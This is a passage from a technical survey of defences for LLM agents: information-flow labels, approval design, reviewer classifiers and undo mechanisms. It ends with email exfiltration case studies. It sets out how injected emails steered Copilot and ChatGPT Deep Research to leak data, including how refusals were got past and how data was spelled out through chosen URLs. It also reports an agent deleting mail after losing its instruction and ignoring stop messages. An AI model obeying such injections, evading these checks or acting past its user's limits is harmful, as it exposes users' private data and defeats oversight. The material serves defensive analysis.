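The call fails on both counts, no matter how well the stranger's email deceived the quarantined model. If the user had asked only to send the invoice to the accountant, the program would have taken the address from `find_contact`, and a policy that trusts the address book would have allowed the email. However, an address that the assistant had saved to the address book from incoming mail would lose its untrusted label.

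The labels record where data came from, not whether it is accurate. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small formal language and runs an example in which an email contains an injection. The quarantined model extracts the right recipient despite the injection, but the address is still labeled untrusted. In the invoice example, the system would therefore refuse a genuine change of address from the accountant, just as it would refuse the fraudulent one. Willison notes that the system could instead ask the user to approve an unknown address.

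A program can also reveal private data through the actions it takes. Suppose it sends a client the fixed sentence "Please call us" only if a private file lists the client as a credit risk. The sentence comes from the user's request, so its labels permit anyone to read it, but a client who receives it learns that the file lists them as a credit risk. CaMeL has a strict mode that adds the condition's labels to everything that depends on the condition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that labels which ignore such conditions aren't sufficient for every program, though its proofs don't cover the strict mode. Blocked calls can also leak private data if an attacker can see their arguments, but the name of the blocked tool reveals nothing.

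### What CaMeL costs

The revised CaMeL paper reports that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with the defence and 84% without it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much worse result for CaMeL. A competing team adapted CaMeL's published code to its own AgentDojo set-up. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%, while the team's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. The gap between 77% and 30% shows how much the result depends on the model and the set-up, and both teams had a stake in how CaMeL performed.

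The tools' documentation may explain part of the difference. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that handles the result before any result exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the format of a tool's output. It had to add the format to every description to get reasonable performance, as the original CaMeL work had done.

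CaMeL can also waste work because it checks a policy only when the program reaches a tool call. A long program may read dozens of documents and then fail at its last line. CaMeLoT checks the program before running it. It converts the code into a set of possible states and uses a model checker, a program that tests a rule on every path through those states. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads messages in a channel, extracts Bob's address and writes to him. If recipients must come from a trusted source, this program fails the check before it calls any tool, and the privileged model receives the path that broke the rule so that it can write a better program.

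CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. It treats every loop as if it could stop or continue at each iteration, which keeps the number of states finite but sometimes leads it to reject a safe program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still have to be checked when the program runs.

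### Labels on the context in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next call after each result, but also labels the context. If untrusted text enters the context, FIDES labels the whole context untrusted, because no one can tell which parts influenced the model's next call.

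Labels combine by fixed rules. If a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, it is trusted only if both of them are. Its permitted readers are those who may read both:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

One FIDES policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only from a trusted context. Another allows data *d* to go to a set of recipients *T* only if all of them may read it:

T ⊆ R(d).

FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing untrusted results in variables, much as Willison's controller does. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool by name, have a quarantined model process it, or open it, which triggers restrictions.

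FIDES can also limit how much information untrusted text can convey. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails, and constrained decoding restricts its answer to yes or no. The answer's label includes this restriction, and a policy may let the planning model act on the answer because a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. A second query extracts the date and names into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar. A hostile email can still create a false meeting, but it can't get the assistant to forward the user's mail.

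Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent.

| Setting | No policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies, according to the paper's summary. Compared with the basic planner without policies, FIDES lost 34 points on average over the four settings. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss and raised the completion rate for travel from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well handle the variables better.

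The paper reports that 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without policies. Hiding text in variables cut this to 21, which still succeeded because the planning model could open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With policies, no attack succeeded.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) objects to the usual way of measuring how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness. It argues that, in practice, developers require a person to approve an undefended agent's consequential calls rather than letting it act freely. The paper therefore counts the tasks each agent can finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential call finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks on its own. Labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

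Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It is built on FIDES, but its planning model also receives the policies and the current labels, so it can avoid opening a variable that would block a later step. It can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so an eleventh task added by an attacker would also become trusted.

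### Checking the program's types

TACIT, a system from Odersky and colleagues, checks a program before it runs. The agent writes its actions in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler can track capabilities, in Hardy's older sense of tokens that grant the use of a resource. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function can use, and the compiler rejects any function that uses one outside its list.

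Private data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can transform the contents only with a function that has no capabilities at all:

```scala
payslip.map(text => text.toUpperCase)   // accepted
payslip.map(text => file.write(text))   // rejected
```

If the agent prints the result, the user sees the text, but the planning model receives only `Classified(****)`. The program can summarise a private document by sending it to a separate trusted model, whose answer stays in the `Classified` wrapper.

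| | CaMeL | FIDES | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planning model receives | The user's request | Tool results, with untrusted parts hidden | Everything except classified data |
| What the software tracks | The sources and readers of each value | The trust level and readers of each value and of the context | The resources that each piece of code can use |
| When it checks | Before each tool call | Before each tool call | Before the program runs |

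The systems also defend against different parties. CaMeL and FIDES assume the planning model is trustworthy and the data may be hostile. Odersky and colleagues assume the planning model may serve an attacker, so their wrapper would also protect secrets from a model with a backdoor. But TACIT doesn't stop hostile text from influencing the agent. If the assistant may write to any address and the invoice is not classified, a program that sends it to the stranger will compile. A developer could prevent this by classifying invoices and providing one operation that sends them only to listed accountants.

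In a test with a folder of secrets, two models each made 131 attempts at tasks that included injections and direct requests for the secrets. Neither model revealed a secret when the wrapper was on. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 11 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections even without the wrapper, so the wrapper helped it only when the user's own prompt asked for secrets.

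Odersky and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with o4-mini, a model for which CaMeL's results were available.

| Setting | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The paper calls these ranges comparable, despite a gap of more than 28 points in the office setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems were closer in the office setting, but TACIT was far ahead on travel, where CaMeL completed only 1.4% of tasks. CaMeL completed 74.3% with o4-mini, so the 1.4% seems more likely to result from a fault in the run than from the design.

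The models performed about as well when they had to write Scala. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a coding benchmark, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

### Agents that control a screen

An agent that uses a website normally reads the screen before each action, and the screen contains untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged model write the entire plan before any model processes a screenshot. The plan has branches for what the agent might find, such as a login page or a cookie notice. As the plan runs, a quarantined model examines screenshots to answer yes-or-no questions and supply the coordinates for each click.

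These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the ordinary tools in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Where the researchers allowed several attempts, they counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so those scores are higher than a user could rely on.

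Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but false content can still determine which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their example, the plan tells the agent to close a cookie notice if there is one, and an advertiser designs a banner that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model returns the banner's coordinates, and the click opens the attacker's website. A policy on the click can't easily prevent this because it can check only the coordinates. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, and designed an attack on each check.

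*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) moves the check to the network, where the effect of a click is visible again. Its system, COBRA, gives each branch a list of permitted websites and tools before the agent starts. Proxies then compare every web request and MCP call with the current branch's list. If the list for closing cookie notices doesn't include the advertiser's site, a request to that site fails. On-screen content can't extend the list. If the planning model predicts that the choice of branch could depend only on untrusted content, it asks the user first.

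### When an outside document decides the next step

Some requests, such as doing what the landlord's email asks, require the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the correct sequence of calls depends on data the agent must read. It did in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks.

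FIDES failed many of the banking tasks by design. The user had asked the agent to read a bill or a letter and act on it, but the policy blocked the payment once the agent had read the document. A better model can't remove this conflict, because the user has asked for exactly what the policy forbids. A developer can reduce the document to a few checked fields or ask the user to endorse it. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper that is explicit about this tradeoff. Its patterns make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

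Labels can also spread until the policy allows very little. Suppose the assistant writes a note that draws on the invoice, which the user and the accountant may read, and on a supplier's email, which the user and the supplier may read. Under the rule for combining readers, only the user may read the note, so the assistant can't send it to the accountant or the supplier. The note may contain nothing confidential from the email, but the software can't determine this from the labels. Trust labels have the same effect. In the Slack setting, the basic agent fell from 93.3% to 20.0% because the policy blocked most of what it needed to do after one untrusted message.

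### False content that breaks no rule

An attacker can do harm through a call that the policies allow. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but let the summary's text depend on untrusted mail. One of the emails can then make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, and the call that sends it to the colleague still satisfies every policy.

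The one attack that AgentDojo scored as successful against TACIT was of this kind. The user wanted to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since anyone may read public reviews. This fairly defends the type system, but the agent still passed the attacker's advertisement to the user.

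A stricter policy could require every argument of a call to come from trusted sources. The assistant could then no longer send anyone a summary of outside mail.

### Who assigns the labels

The guarantees of all these systems depend on labels and policies that people have to write. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, but he is nervous about any design that expects users to think about security policies. He says he finds Amazon's permission system hard even after two decades of work on application security.

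The tests avoid most of this difficulty. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their policies started with a complete list of the places where hostile text could appear, which the administrator of a real mailbox doesn't have. Marking every field untrusted would be safe but would block much of the agent's work, and one wrongly trusted field could let an attack through.

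These designs treat some text, including tool descriptions, as trusted by assumption. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees, like those of FIDES and CaMeL, don't cover hostile instructions in a tool's description. In CaMeL, the privileged model would directly receive the weather tool's false rule about invoices. The model might then write the stranger's address into the program, and the interpreter would label the address as trusted.

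## Human approval, undo and limits on damage

When a user types only "clear out the files I don't need", a fixed rule can't determine whether they want an old report deleted, and a language model can only guess. The harness can ask the user for approval before it runs the call to delete the report, or it can run the call immediately if the user can undo it or the damage is sure to stay small.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agents in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 request approval while they work.

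### What the user has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

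The researchers tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
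| The same facts, with a sentence connecting the earlier steps to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor's case, the connecting sentence says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. It is uncertain whether the connecting sentence itself helped, because the adjusted estimate is 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best design, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and people who rarely see a bad request will probably check less carefully than the volunteers did.

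### Why the model's own description is a poor basis for consent

Many approval requests show the agent's description of what it is about to do. If a hostile email has changed the API call, it may also have changed the description, because the same model writes both from the same context.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a user who wants a report emailed to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to another address and leaves this out of its description of the email. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they received only the agent's description, and all refused it when a separate program had built the approval request from the call's arguments.

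Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when shown the agent's description and 98% of the time when shown the arguments. They refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%. No people took part, so the experiment shows how much the descriptions left out, but not how often a person would notice the missing information in the arguments.

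Joshi's checklist puts the harness's own warning ahead of the model's explanation. Joshi also recommends displaying invisible characters as codes, because they can disguise a command.

### Binding the approval to the call

The call that runs must be the one the user approved. If the harness records only that the user approved `send_email`, the agent can change the recipient's address afterwards. European payment law addresses a similar problem. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires that the payer be told the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both.

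Kodathala and colleagues apply this idea to tool calls with a gateway that the agent can't alter.

1. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form and stores it.
2. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if any argument changes.
3. It builds the approval request from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a key that the agent can't reach.
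5. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once.

In scripted tests, an agent that changed the arguments after approval, or reused an old approval, succeeded every time when the approval named only a session and never against this gateway. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted request on the agent's own computer, but the experiments never compromised that computer's display. In four of the eight existing agent runtimes also tested, the action could still change after approval.

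If several approval requests are open at once, the user's answer can also reach the wrong one. Joshi therefore gives each request an identifier and withdraws all open requests when the user presses Stop. A standing permission to run a command outside the sandbox should cover only that exact command, byte for byte.

### Approval fatigue

An approval step offers no protection if the user approves without reading. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

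Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests.

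Some users turn off approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or deadline pressure. A harness that treats them as a sign of growing trust could therefore grant permissions nobody meant to give.

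*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, doing better than Anthropic's testers. The plain-language requests and short session may explain the difference. The remaining approvals weren't all mistakes. Thirty of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might appreciate.

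Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". Those rules led to the group being asked about 199 unrequested actions, and they approved 133. Overall, the group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 40%.

### A second model as the reviewer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they can't inspect or control much. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, *auto mode*, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026.

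Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules approve file reads and edits inside the project, and most other calls go to a classifier, a second language model. The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block each call, then reconsiders only the calls it would block, this time with written reasoning. Claude receives the reason for a refusal and can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user to decide.

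| Test | Error measured | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real calls that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% amounts to about nine calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

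In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the classifier alone.

An agent and the model that reviews its calls can make the same errors. If the agent makes a harmful call with probability *p*, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those calls, the chance of harm is *pm*. A general test of the reviewer may underestimate *m*, because whatever misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Wang and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: an injection that sways one language model can sway another, and no model has access to private facts that the user never wrote down.

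Anthropic addresses the first problem by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's calls, without tool results or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to an outside address, the classifier can reject the resulting call without processing the file. But the missing tool results can also be useful evidence. If Claude issues a call to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the ID came from a search result or Claude made it up. The second problem remains, because a reviewer without information about which of two accountants the user meant can't correct the agent's choice.

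In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The models resisted nearly all of the attempts without auto mode too, so the test shows little about the classifier. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative because OpenAI's automatic reviewer lowered the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

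### GoEX and judging the result

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind Gorilla, proposes asking for the user's approval after an action runs instead of before, provided that the user can undo the action or has accepted a limit on the damage. The paper argues that people often judge a result more easily than the code that will produce it. For example, a user who can't read a database command may still notice that it deleted half the customer records.

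GoEX pairs each API call with a *reversal call* meant to undo it. It looks for one in a table, and if there is none, it has a language model write one and records whether it worked. This is meant to limit the model to one mistake per API, though even one may be too many if the action matters. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table by hand and restrict the agent to the calls in it. A reversal call needs the right arguments as well as the right name, since undoing a Slack message means deleting that message and no others.

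A second method, for files and databases, is to save the earlier state. GoEX can keep versions of a folder with Git, a version-control program, and it could copy an email before deleting it. For databases, it can hold a transaction open until the user either commits the changes, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back. This is more reliable than a reversal command written by a model, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. If the user chooses reversal commands instead, GoEX first tests the action and its reversal on a small copy of the database in a container. A language model also writes that test, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the commands and the test.

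Keeping every earlier state would take too much storage, so the paper proposes grouping actions between *commit points*, where the system saves a state it can return to. It would also let users require a group to be *atomic*, meaning that either every action takes effect or none does. For example, if an agent booked a room but couldn't invite the guests, the system would cancel the booking.

No API call can reliably undo a sent email. For such actions, GoEX uses *damage confinement*, in which the user limits in advance what the agent can affect. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse the agent any access to their bank. The prototype looks for the name of a service in the user's request and releases only that service's credential. This check is crude, because a request that says "don't post this on Slack" would also release the Slack credential.

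The paper suggests that services offer a "dry run", which would show the result of a call before it takes effect. It describes a design and gives no measurements of how often undo works.

### Holding actions until the task is ready

A reversal is itself an action that needs its own permissions, can fail, and may leave some outside consequences in place, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. Database researchers have used such *compensating actions* since the 1980s, in a method called Sagas. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) brought the method to language-model agents by writing the compensating actions when it builds the plan and running them in reverse order if a step fails.

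*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to hold back actions that compensation can't repair. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations go through immediately because Atomix can cancel them, although the hotel may charge a cancellation fee. Atomix holds the email and notifies the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

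One test used 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task had failed or changed. Compensation alone let 400 through, while Atomix let none through and still delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older methods also let none through, but they needed more code for each tool. The result depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. When they mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails were sent. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together, since the first may succeed and the second fail.

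Atomix doesn't check whether the held email should be sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds that check by treating the whole task as one transaction. It makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. At the end, it checks all the steps together before releasing anything. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a team's chat. Each step looks normal on its own, but Cordon has recorded that the post derives from the log and can block the post.

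Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test, while a set of checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built both the test and those checks, so the comparison may favour their design. Holding everything until the end also doesn't suit every task, because an agent that needs the accountant's answer before it can continue has to send the question first.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found only 27 with any way to roll back changes.

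### Reversibility and delay

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Deleting a file is minor if there is a backup but may be disastrous otherwise.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | Delete the draft | Nothing outside the mailbox |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the backup | Changes made since the backup are lost |
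| Making a refundable booking | Cancel it | A fee |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read or copied the original |
| Making a payment that has settled | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse or have spent it |

A harness can run the first of these without asking and request permission only for the last two. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. Reading is harder to place in this order, because it changes nothing but can still expose a secret to the model.

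Delay can move an action up the table. While an email waits in an outbox, cancelling it is as easy as deleting a draft. Suppose someone notices a wrong email after ten minutes on average, with the same chance of noticing in every minute. If the harness holds each email for *T* minutes, the chance of catching the error in time is

P = 1 − e^(−*T*/10).

A 30-second hold would catch about 5% of the errors and a 30-minute hold about 95%, but neither helps if nobody looks at the outbox. The hold must also be outside the agent's control, or the agent could release the email early.

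A queue lets the user review several actions together, which may get more of their attention than a separate request for each one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

For actions that can't wait, the harness can limit how many run before someone checks. If an assistant can send ten emails an hour and the user looks at the Sent folder once a day, up to 240 wrong emails could go out between checks. The limit has to apply to the combined total of actions, because an agent can split one large action into several small ones. By default, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built requires a new approval once a user's agents have taken five actions, or spent $200, within ten minutes.

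## Sending email

An assistant that needs new approval after five actions can still do serious harm by email, because it can send a contract or a password to a stranger in a single message.

### Why a mailbox is hard to protect

A mailbox alone gives an assistant all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and a hostile email can reach the model without the user opening it. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), by Considus, the developer of a server that connects assistants to Proton Mail, calls the inbox "a dialogue-box that strangers can write into".

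The mailbox also gives access to other accounts. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An attacker who has neither the user's password for a shop nor the password to the mailbox can request a reset link for the shop account, then use a hostile email to get the assistant to forward the link.

Mail sent by the assistant comes from the user's real address, which fraudsters normally have to imitate. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which fraudsters posed as the chief executives of target companies and asked accounts payable staff for nearly $50,000. The emails included a fake invoice and a fake forwarded conversation to make them look genuine. An attacker who could steer an executive's assistant could reply to a real conversation from the executive's account.

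### How data leaves a mailbox

Removing `send_email` prevents only one kind of data leak. A web address can carry data, so an attacker can also leak data through any program they can get to request one.

| Exit | What makes the data leave | Where software can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent mail, or a rule that forwards mail automatically | The mail service accepts the call | A gateway that checks recipients |
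| A link in the assistant's answer | The user clicks it | The app that displays the answer |
| An image in the answer | The app loads it automatically | The app that displays the answer |
| A web-browsing tool | The agent opens an address | The network rules around the tool |
| A calendar invitation | The calendar service emails the guests | A gateway that checks guests |
| A draft | The user sends it, or opens it and an image loads | The mail program |

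*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link as invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. By June 2025, according to Willison (2025), leaks through links had appeared in a dozen products.

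### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a later attack on the same Copilot, needed no click. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker sent one email and waited for the user to ask Copilot a question. The email covered many routine office topics, which made Copilot's search more likely to retrieve it. Copilot then put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image.

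Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past each safeguard:

1. A classifier screened incoming text for injections. It missed this email, which read like a request to a human employee and never mentioned AI.
2. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
3. The user's browser loaded images automatically, though only from a list of approved sites.
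4. One approved site, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch pages from other sites on request. It passed the data to the attacker's server.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a review of its tools would have found no way for it to write to a stranger. The model made an error by following the email, but the leak also depended on the links between Copilot, the browser and Teams. If the browser had loaded no outside images and Teams had fetched no outside pages, the automatic leak would have failed whatever the model wrote. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise observes that every component in such a chain can look legitimate on its own.

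EchoLeak showed that a working product could leak data this way. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from incoming external content. Such a filter has to recognise every form an attacker might use. An app that never loads external images avoids this problem, but its users can't see those images.

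### ShadowLeak and the repair that fell short

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, ChatGPT's mode for long research tasks, when it is connected to a user's Gmail. In the demonstration, the user asked for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. One of those emails came from the attacker and contained hidden instructions. Following them, the agent took an employee's name and home address from another email and opened a URL that contained both.

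The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the browsing tool ran, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's network monitoring could block it.

Radware needed several attempts to get the agent to send the data out. The agent refused a plain request and then a disguised one, and it treated the attacker's web address as suspicious. The request that worked claimed official authorisation and had the agent encode the data before sending it, which hid the data from later checks. Radware reports that this request succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. The model's judgement failed, and so did the harness's permissions, which let an agent with a mailbox in its context open any web address.

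Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that after the fix, ChatGPT could only open web addresses exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add data to them. Radware's second attack instead conveyed data through the choice of address. The email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit and one for a space, and the agent spelled out the secret by opening the addresses for its characters in order.

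If an agent can choose among *n* addresses, each request can convey up to log₂ *n* bits. With 26 letters, 10 digits and a space,

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits,

so sixteen requests can leak a sixteen-character password of lower-case letters and digits. OpenAI's rule controlled each address but not the sequence of choices.

OpenAI fixed this second flaw on 16 December 2025. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the company restricted the agent from opening links that come from emails, with some exceptions. This rule is stronger because it stops the email's sender from choosing where the agent goes, but it also blocks many links the user would want the agent to open.

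Radware also made the attack spread by having the agent collect addresses from the inbox and leak them to Radware's server, which sent the same hostile email to each one. Another version used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had blocked chats from using memory after they used Gmail, but a chat could still use memory first and then Gmail.

### An inbox deleted without an attacker

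In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness shortened the earlier context to make room, a process called *compaction*, and lost her instruction.

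The agent then began deleting mail in bulk. Yue's messages from her phone, including "STOP OPENCLAW", had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

Reports differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, in a summary marked as AI-generated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot refer to moving mail to the trash, so she may have been able to restore it.

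The main failure was in the harness. It dropped the user's rule from the context, allowed bulk deletion without approval, and had no stop command that worked from the phone. The model is harder to judge because Yue's account doesn't establish whether her later messages reached it while the commands were running. If they did, the model's judgement also failed. A gateway rule requiring approval for each deletion would have survived compaction because it would have been outside the context.

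### The invoice fraud of October 2026

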